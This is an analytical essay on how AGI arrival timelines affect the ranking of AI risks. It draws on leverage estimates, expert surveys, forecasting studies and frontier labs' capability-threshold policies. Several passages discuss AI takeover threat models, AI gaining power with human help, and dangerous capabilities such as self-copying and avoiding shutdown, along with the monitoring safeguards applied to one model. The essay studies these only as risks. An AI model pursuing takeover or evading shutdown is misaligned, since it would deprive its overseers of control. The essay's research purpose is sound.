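The argument depends on how quickly extra work loses its value. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more unit of work then raises that chance in proportion to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work the problem will receive before its deadline. If a problem will receive ten times as much work because its deadline is later, a unit of work on it now does a tenth as much good.

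The median estimate from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was that AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later. But they thought people could see what the early problem needed 1.5 times as clearly, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22, 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on AI soon was about three times as valuable as extra work on AI later.

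Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work on a problem attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the total now would leave it 1% higher at every later date, so the length of time available no longer matters. The amount of work already done matters instead, because it is easier to add 1% to a small total. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later arrival of AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on its early arrival.

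Both models use the same probabilities but give opposite answers. People's estimates also differed so much that the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 using the lowest estimate of every number and about 153 using the highest. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion. Even if Ruth and Colin agreed on every date, they would still need to settle how much good their work would do.

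If the estimate of past work stays the same, early work comes out ahead in the second model once AI is more than a third as likely to arrive soon as to arrive later. The probabilities have since changed, and many current forecasters would put that ratio well above a third.

### MacAskill and Taylor's estimates

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to estimate the leverage of particular arrival years in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026). By leverage they meant how much good people could do if a given year turned out to be the right one, regardless of how likely that was. Their scenarios give dates for the full automation of AI research and development, which may come before AGI.

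| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's top US companies | Probably the US, possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
| Progress after automation | Very fast, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| State of the world | Much like today, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI | Governments and firms have used AI for a decade | AI has been part of the economy for many years |

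They then divide safety work into work that makes takeover less likely and work that improves the future if there is no takeover, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups. In the forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, they score a future after takeover as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. If *P* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *V* is the value of the future without takeover, the expected value of the future is *P* × *V*.

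The value of each kind of work therefore depends on how well the other problem goes. Preventing takeover, for example, is worth less if the resulting future would be poor. Suppose *P* is 0.8 and *V* is 0.2. Raising *P* by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, to their product. Raising *V* by 0.01 adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, which is four times as much.

MacAskill and Taylor estimate *V* for each scenario by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on there having been no takeover and on everything in the rows above it having gone well.

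| Probability | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold some of the power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
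| They reflect well and can trade with people who have other values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. This error makes 2035 look 93% better than 2045, when by her factors it is about 75% better. MacAskill's 2045 figure is off only in the last digit. With both figures corrected, 2035 is still the best of the three years for both authors.

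A middle date does best because a later arrival lowers some risks and raises others. More time gives institutions more warning, lets them respond more competently, and makes a coup by a few people in the leading country less likely. But it also makes China more likely to lead, and both authors think Chinese dominance would carry a higher risk of extreme concentration of power.

Taylor's rough figures for her first row show that the arrival date can change which risk is larger within a single category. For 2027, she gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead and puts the risk of a coup at 22% if it does, which contributes about 19 percentage points of risk. Chinese dominance contributes about 5. For 2045, the US contribution falls to between 2 and 3 points and the Chinese contribution rises to about 25. The total hardly changes, so "concentration of power" might keep the same place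 in a ranking, but a foundation that cared about it should fund very different work.

Taylor's estimates of the value are also about four to five times MacAskill's, mainly because she is much more optimistic that people with good enough values will hold some power. This gap is much larger than the difference between years, since moving from the worst year to the best raises the value by less than a factor of two on either set of estimates. If *P* is the same for both, reducing takeover risk should look four or five times as valuable to Taylor as to MacAskill, compared with improving the future by a given amount. Disagreement about these estimates could therefore change the order of the risks even if everyone knew when AI research would be automated.

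The leverage of work against takeover also depends on how much risk people could remove in each scenario. MacAskill and Taylor think this is probably greater on short timelines, because the risk is higher to begin with and fewer governments and philanthropists will have had time to deal with it. On MacAskill's numbers, someone should focus on a 2027 arrival only if they could reduce takeover risk about 1.5 times as much in that scenario as in a 2035 one. On Taylor's numbers, about 1.3 times is enough.

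Their advice therefore depends on what a person has to offer:

- Researchers and policy specialists who know the field and can start at once should probably aim at short timelines when they work on takeover.
- Funders working on takeover should aim closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. A longer period also gives them time to build organisations and perhaps to pay for large amounts of AI labour.
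- People trying to improve the future without takeover should tentatively aim at long timelines, such as 2045, because the chance of avoiding takeover rises with time. The authors couldn't tell whether there would also be more scope to improve that future.

This resembles the first version of the invented example, but it doesn't prove that the order of risks reverses. MacAskill and Taylor compare how much the same kind of work is worth at different arrival dates, without ranking different kinds of work at any one date. If takeover work were worth 10 with an early arrival and 9 with a late one, and work on concentration of power were worth 4 early and 8 late, their advice could be right about both and takeover would still come first either way.

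They are also very cautious about the numbers. They call the note rough, and Taylor describes several of her estimates as "illegible guesses". They first expected the future to be best on long timelines, then changed their minds, partly because they had underestimated how much China's influence might grow. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. Their main point is that people have to consider the value of the future they are saving as well as their chance of saving it.

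The forecasts of November 2026 gave the 2027 scenario a much higher probability, but by then there was less time to act in it. An eighteen-month project started when MacAskill and Taylor wrote could have finished before the end of 2027, but one started in December 2026 can't. Leverage on a short timeline falls as its deadline approaches, so anyone who updates the probabilities must also update the old estimates of leverage.

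### Reasons to aim early or late

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives several reasons for concentrating on early arrival. If AGI arrives early, few people will have worked on the risks by then, so each contributes more. The companies, methods and officials that will matter are also easier to predict. Preparing for early AGI also has option value, because someone who does so and turns out to be wrong has time to make another plan, while someone who prepares for late AGI may not.

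On the other hand, many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later. Some work has to be done in sequence, such as building a movement or negotiating certain international agreements. Delaney adds that policies with little chance under the current US administration may do better under another, and that people with more time may reach a much better future.

Pessimism about early AGI can be a reason to focus on either the early or the late case. Suppose AGI has a 25% chance of arriving early, and the chance of takeover is 20% if it does and 2% if it arrives late. The early case then accounts for 5 percentage points of takeover risk and the late case for 1.5, which is a good reason to concentrate on preventing takeover in the early case, even though it is less likely. But if takeover is almost certain in the early case whatever anyone does, effort will achieve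 more in the late case, where the outcome is still open.

Delaney leans slightly towards early arrival and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. That date is around the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026, and some time between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's. Ruth and Colin could therefore follow the same rule and still plan for different years. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and thinks people should specialise even if they all believe the same forecast, with staff at leading AI companies focusing on very short timelines and school students on longer ones.

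One reader proposed a table with projects as rows, periods of arrival as columns, and a rough rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. Ruth and Colin could fill it in together without agreeing on how likely each period is, because each rating assumes that AGI arrives in that period. They would see which projects do well in every column, and would need to argue about probabilities only if the best project differed between columns.

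Small differences in those ratings can matter as much as differences in dates. *Timelines to what? A proposal*, on the blog Multiplier, considers someone who might spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree and then be 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Using rough figures from Greenblatt, it assigns 15% of the important decisions about AI to the years before 2029 and 45% to the years from 2029 to 2036. The student would miss the 15% but gain the equivalent of 18% later (40% of 45%), so the degree is worth taking.

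In the post's next scenario, work before 2029 has three times as much leverage as later work. By waiting, the student would now give up the equivalent of 45% to gain 18%, so they should start work immediately. A multiplier of just over 1.2 would have reversed the decision. The figure of three comes from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question and, according to the post, could be totally wrong.

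### Accidents and misuse

The date can also affect how likely each risk is. In a comment on *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 forum post, one reader claimed that shorter timelines raise the risk of accidents and lower the risk of misuse. The reader used "accidents" to mean harm that happens because researchers haven't yet solved the technical problem of making AI safe, which is close to misalignment. If this is right, early AGI is a reason to rank misalignment higher.

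There are good arguments for the claim about accidents. According to the post, much safety research is serial, with each result building on earlier ones, so adding more people can't fully replace lost years. MacAskill and Taylor also think takeover is probably more likely on short timelines. But they acknowledge that short timelines may help in one way, because current models gain a good understanding of human values from human writing, which a later kind of AI might lack.

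The claim about misuse is weaker, and the reader gives no reason for it. If AGI came later, more people would have access to AI that can help design a pathogen, but governments would also have longer to build defences. Taylor's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe such as war or a pandemic rises only from 3% for 2027 to 5% for 2045, while her estimate of the risk of a coup in a dominant US falls from 22% to 7%. Coups and engineered pandemics are both misuse, so "misuse" is too broad a heading to move up or down the list as a whole.

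The reader and Forethought also disagree about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The reader expects shorter timelines to make takeoff slower, while MacAskill and Taylor expect them to make it faster. They may disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The post argues that investing early prevents a build-up of cheap computing power that would allow a sudden jump later. MacAskill and Taylor argue that if AGI does arrive early, progress must have been easier than expected and will probably stay easy. Both arguments could be true, but a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the first, while one preparing for whatever happens needs the second.

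### Whether work for late arrival can wait

People who favour short timelines often reply that nobody has to choose, because work on early scenarios has to happen now in case AGI arrives early, and if it arrives late there will be time for everything else. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* adds that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AGI arrives late, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if it arrives early.

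To test this reply on the first version of the invented example, suppose the foundation will have a second grant to make if AGI doesn't arrive early, and that neither kind of work loses value by waiting. Funding work on takeover first gives a value of 10 if AGI is early and 3 + 8 = 11 if it is late. Funding work on concentration of power first gives 4 if AGI is early and the same 11 if it is late. Takeover should therefore come first if there is any chance of early arrival, and the size of that chance no longer affects the order.

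Now suppose that waiting cuts the value of work on concentration of power from 8 to 2. Funding work on takeover first still gives 10 if AGI is early but only 5 if it is late. The better order again depends on the date, and it switches when the probability of early AGI crosses 50%. The reply therefore works only if the delayed work loses little of its value.

Some research loses little by being delayed. *You should delay engineering heavy research*, a forum post from early 2025, compares safety research to space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 might overtake one launched in 2025. If AI halves a project's coding time every year, a researcher who waits two years needs only a quarter of the coding time. The post's author reviewed a year of their own papers and judged that half had been mistimed. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic strengthens this argument. But the author makes an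 exception for work that has to influence policy or persuade other researchers, because ideas take time to spread.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained why some kinds of work are more valuable early and others later. People see distant problems poorly, so specific research done decades early may address the wrong danger. Ord thought such research could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Work that increases or better directs future effort, such as training, raising money and building a movement, could be worth ten times more if people do it early.

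Waiting to start a movement can leave it much smaller later. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, at 10% to 25% a year. A similar movement that began five years late and grew at those rates would be 38% to 67% smaller at any later date. The gap would shrink if growth levelled off, as Ord expects it to once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to persuade.

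A more ambitious version of the reply would leave every problem except alignment to superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the others and a misaligned one would make them irrelevant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) agrees that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand when AI may soon do it far faster. But it argues that some dangers will arrive before AI can help with them. For example, people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company, and they would then control the superintelligence meant to restore the balance of power.

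The paper also suggests that such a power grab is likely to become possible before AI takeover does, because AI systems would find it easier to take control with help from people who already had power than alone. This order doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But the danger that comes first doesn't necessarily deserve priority, since it may be smaller or harder to prevent.

Other opportunities to act end before the danger arrives. Countries are now setting rules for autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build later. New officials and company heads can stay in their posts for years, so whoever holds power when AGI arrives may have gained it well before. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once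 one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

Even someone who expects AGI after 2045 has good reason not to put off work on concentration of power. A large coding project can wait until better AI makes it easier, but rivals have to agree to share power before either is clearly ahead, and one could pull ahead years before AGI arrives.

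## What expert rankings and disagreements show

Ruth and Colin ranked the same two risks in opposite orders because they disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Saeri and colleagues show that a group of real experts can still produce a ranking when their timelines differ. They asked 272 experts to rate the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy without asking for their timelines.

### Ranking 24 risks without an AGI date

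Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts came from 37 countries, and each had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or published several substantial pieces about it. They rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it, and the number who did ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

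For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once for "business as usual", where organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", where they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

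Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

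| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

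"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the pressure on rival companies or states to release unsafe systems. Adding these percentages would not give the probability of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and different kinds of catastrophe would probably occur together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that probability.

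For some decisions, the order of the risks hardly matters. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary of the study, most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require someone to reduce it. A regulator who accepted that rule and these estimates would have to act on all 18 risks that reach 10%. It is somewhat uncertain which risks do, since the interval for false information runs from below 10% to well above it.

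### What the five-year window does

The experts could answer without agreeing about AGI because the survey covered a fixed five-year period. Ruth and Colin can each estimate how much harm AI will do by September 2030, whatever they think will happen afterwards. Saeri and colleagues chose five years so that experts could draw on visible trends and still allow for a jump in AI's abilities. They thought three years would tie the answers too closely to current systems, while ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results much more useful.

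The answers still depended on timelines. The survey has no question about the pace of AI progress, and its two scenarios differ only in what people do about the risks. Each expert therefore had to imagine how capable AI would be by 2030, and their written comments show that they imagined different levels of capability.

One expert who rated misalignment expected that, by 2030, leading models would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person 40 to 80 hours. A misaligned system with that ability could carry out a long and sophisticated attack on critical infrastructure. Another expert expected many narrow systems instead, each pursuing a limited goal such as raising profits or running a power grid, and therefore predicted many smaller harms. A third doubted that AI could set its own goals yet.

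The same percentage can hide opposite beliefs about AGI. The experts' average chance of a catastrophe from misalignment was about 17% under business as usual. Suppose Ruth and Colin both give that figure. Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI within the window, with a 25% chance of catastrophe if it comes and 5% if it doesn't. Colin gives AGI only a 10% chance, but he thinks the world would be so unprepared that catastrophe would then be 80% likely, against 10% otherwise:

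- Ruth: 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%
- Colin: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%

If both learned that AGI would arrive before September 2030, Ruth's estimate would rise to 25% and Colin's to 80%. If they learned that it wouldn't, hers would fall to 5% and his to 10%. A survey could separate these beliefs by asking each expert for two estimates, one assuming AGI arrives within the window and one assuming it doesn't.

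The window also excludes harm after 2030. One expert thought catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare were reasonably likely in the 2030s, but could give this little weight in the survey. If Colin expects a takeover in 2045, that expectation adds nothing to his score for misalignment, even if the work to prevent the takeover has to start now. Another expert raised the same problem about people losing control over their own lives to AI, and suspected that the worst outcomes might come later but that all the leverage for avoiding them might lie within the next five years.

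Saeri and colleagues did not ask how hard each risk would be to reduce or which protections would work. A funder can use their figures to estimate the danger over five years but not how much good a grant would do, and needs both to decide what to fund. Saeri and colleagues say that decision-makers may prefer to work on a moderate risk that is easy to fix rather than a catastrophic one that nobody can reduce.

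The severity scale also does not separate extinction from smaller catastrophes, because its top level starts at a million deaths. An expert who feared human extinction would mark the same level as one who feared a pandemic that killed millions. Some entries could reach that level without any deaths. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would be $100 billion, even in a future that was good for society overall.

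The answers are also getting old. The experts gave them before the coding agents of December 2025 changed many people's forecasts, and a quarter of the five-year window has now passed. Saeri and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise to track how expert judgement changes as AI improves.

### How firm the order is

The average severities of the top five risks differ by only 0.05 points on the five-point scale, while the average for every risk is 0.36 to 0.53 points lower under pragmatic mitigations than under business as usual. The experts' ratings are therefore much better evidence that precautions would help than that concentration of power is worse than false information.

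The ranking of risks also depends on the measure. Misalignment has a higher forecast chance of causing a catastrophe (about 17%) than false information (12.8%), but false information is among the top five risks by average severity and misalignment isn't. False information must rank higher on that measure because of harms less severe than catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes would use the same forecasts but rank misalignment higher.

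Precautions also change the order of the risks. Competitive dynamics shares first place on average severity, but with pragmatic mitigations its chance of catastrophe falls to 7%, while environmental harm stays at 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, so experts may have had different policies in mind. The researchers also can't tell whether the risks with large falls are easier to mitigate or just started higher.

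Another question in the same survey produced a different list. All the experts could choose up to three risks that worried them most over the same five years, including risks outside their expertise. The leading choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- concentration of power (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%)
- the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

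Competitive dynamics and false information are missing from this list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity. If the experts had picked their three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk, so the votes show some agreement. But only just over a quarter of the experts picked even the most popular risk.

The experts' reasons suggest that they understood "most concerned" differently. One chose biased systems, scams and misinformation because these harms were already happening. Another left out some very likely risks, such as data leaks, because people would probably deal with them soon, and chose dangers that would be hard to reverse. These two experts could agree completely about what AI will do by 2030 and still choose different risks.

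Some headings are broad enough to hide further disagreement. Under concentration of power, one expert discussed the ten largest companies' share of the American stock market, and another worried about big firms forcing start-ups to sell. Neither harm needs AGI, and both are very different from a small group seizing control of a country. A foundation can't tell from a high average for the heading which of these dangers the experts feared.

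The experts often reached consensus on who should act. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus mainly as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median. For nearly all the risks, the experts gave high responsibility to companies that build general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They disagreed more about groups with moderate responsibility. On severity, they disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

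The panel may also be more worried than experts in general. People concerned about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Experts who disagree about priorities may be disagreeing about what kind of thing AI is. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academic researchers, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field looked for beliefs that tended to occur together.

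The answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view expect future AI to have no goals of its own, believe they could switch off a system that behaved badly, and think others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced AI to develop drives to preserve itself and gain control, and see future systems as more like a new species than software.

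These views affect how people rank risks, whenever they expect AGI to arrive. Someone who sees AI as a tool has little reason to put misalignment first, but can still worry a lot about the people using it. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent named unethical corporations as the most pressing danger, ahead of "evil AI". Another pointed to slow harms such as rising inequality and the loss of a common view of the world. On Ruth and Colin's list, these dangers would count as misuse and systemic risk, and neither respondent gave a date as the reason for putting them first.

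The table shows some of the results. The last three columns are average ratings.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
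| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics are 1.3 points apart on whether AGI is too distant to matter. They are further apart on whether people can turn AI off (1.6 points) and whether its risks are overstated (1.7 points). This suggests that timelines are part of the disagreement but not the largest part. The evidence is weak because only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme.

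The percentages also show that some people take catastrophic risks seriously while thinking AGI is far off. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both. They may have had other catastrophes in mind, or thought that a few specialists should prepare even if most people needn't.

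The "AGI timelines" in Field's results are preferences about when people should build AGI, and those who hold the tool view want it sooner. Field did not ask when AGI would arrive. Even the statement about AGI being too far away combines a date with a judgement about when preparation should start. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 but wants to begin work today would disagree with it, as would someone who expects AGI next year.

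Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But worry about AI may have led some respondents to learn about safety research, since people who already worry have more reason to read it.

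Field also gave each respondent a short, randomly chosen text, ranging from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to an ordinary news story. The shifts in opinion afterwards were too small to distinguish from chance. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test. An earlier project ran a much stronger one, in which people who disagreed had eight weeks to argue.

### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

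The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find out why well-informed people disagree about AI risk. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about the risk. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

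The table gives each group's median answer at the end.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding what happens | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

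The sceptics and the concerned group almost agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century, so their views on its arrival cannot explain why the concerned group's estimate of existential risk is more than 160 times the sceptics'. That ratio would hardly change if everyone became certain that such AI would arrive by 2100 and each group's estimate rose in proportion. The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%.

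The groups could still disagree about when in the century this AI would arrive, and they were 405 years apart on when AI would replace humans as the main force in the world. Someone who expects that change in 2450 has good reason to expect little danger of a takeover before 2100. The two groups therefore do disagree about dates, but the important date is when AI replaces humans as the main force, which comes after the arrival of AI that can do most cognitive work.

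Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many tasks would still need people. The late date follows from these beliefs about what capable AI can achieve. The institute identifies three other sources of disagreement, all of which could remain even if people agreed on every date: how often AI would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

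The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low human well-being. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Because the period and the harms both changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the agreement. Still, the length of a window can affect how much experts seem to disagree, which is a reason for caution about the Delphi study's five-year window.

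The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point. AI's near-term effects on the economy and its progress in many other abilities were weak cruxes.

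After eight weeks of argument, the two groups' median estimates of existential risk had changed little. The sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the arguments were not the reason. Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

The institute traces part of the dispute to more basic beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader of the study suggested that they could hardly avoid this, since anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain why the future will differ from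 the past.

The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these views are. It also predates the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, which superforecasters underestimated more than other groups did. Those underestimates are a reason to doubt the sceptics' late dates, but they are less relevant to whether a very capable AI would have dangerous goals.

### Common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

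The clearest case for the importance of dates comes from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, which disagree by decades about when strong AGI will arrive but support many of the same policies. A joint essay by the two teams in Asterisk grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025. Participants from both sides and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

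Besides those policies, the two teams agree on much about the next few years. They think AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and they think its spread through the economy is generally good because it brings benefits and helps people learn about its risks.

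They also agree on what strong AGI would mean. Before it arrives, they expect AI to behave broadly like other technologies, with people moving to new tasks as AI takes over old ones. If companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, all of them think the world will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. The date matters a great deal to them because they would have to reconsider much of their advice if someone convinced them that strong AGI was coming in 2033.

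When each side expects strong AGI depends on how it thinks strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe a company can build it in a laboratory by making language models larger. They think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. The two sides therefore read the same benchmark results differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see a wide gap between passing a software test and doing a programmer's job, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the gap is smaller and treat some tests as important evidence.

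AI Futures Project's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, which it calls "paradigmatic", is over its forecast that AI will begin improving itself in a rapidly accelerating loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find. Neither side would have a reason to believe a forecast made by averaging their dates.

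Agreeing on a date for automated AI research would settle only part of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system and better design can't remove them. They could accept that companies will automate their research in 2027 and still rank takeover below other risks. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI does start to improve itself in this way. METR's November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic does not meet that condition. If fully automated research arrives in 2027, as Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect, it will, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, be evidence against their view.

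## Acting on observed capabilities instead of predicted dates

Although Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo and Lifland about self-improving AI, the two sides could agree now on what people should do if it appears. They could do this with a capability threshold, which is a stated level of AI ability that triggers a stated response whenever AI reaches it. If each heading in a taxonomy had a threshold, Ruth and Colin could accept the same plan for every risk, even though Ruth would expect to carry it out soon and Colin much later.

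METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published policies with such thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### From a risk to a safeguard

In August 2026, OpenAI went through the whole procedure with Astra, a model it had not yet released:

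1. **Name the risk.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which new abilities could lead to severe harm. One is cybersecurity, where the danger is an attack on critical systems.
2. **Name the ability that would make it serious.** A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on such targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.
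3. **Test for it.** Earlier models had reached only the lower "High" level. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.
4. **Apply the safeguards.** OpenAI isolated the environments in which it tested Astra, restricted the model's network access, strengthened protection against theft and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard.

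Colin could have approved all four steps while expecting AGI after 2045. OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra had the ability, which is sensible when tests are imperfect and missing a threshold could cause serious harm.

Other companies set thresholds for other risks. The table shows the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

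| Risk | Threshold | Part of Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | AI can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filter dangerous requests and keep testing for ways around the filters |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | AI can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing them now requires | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection |
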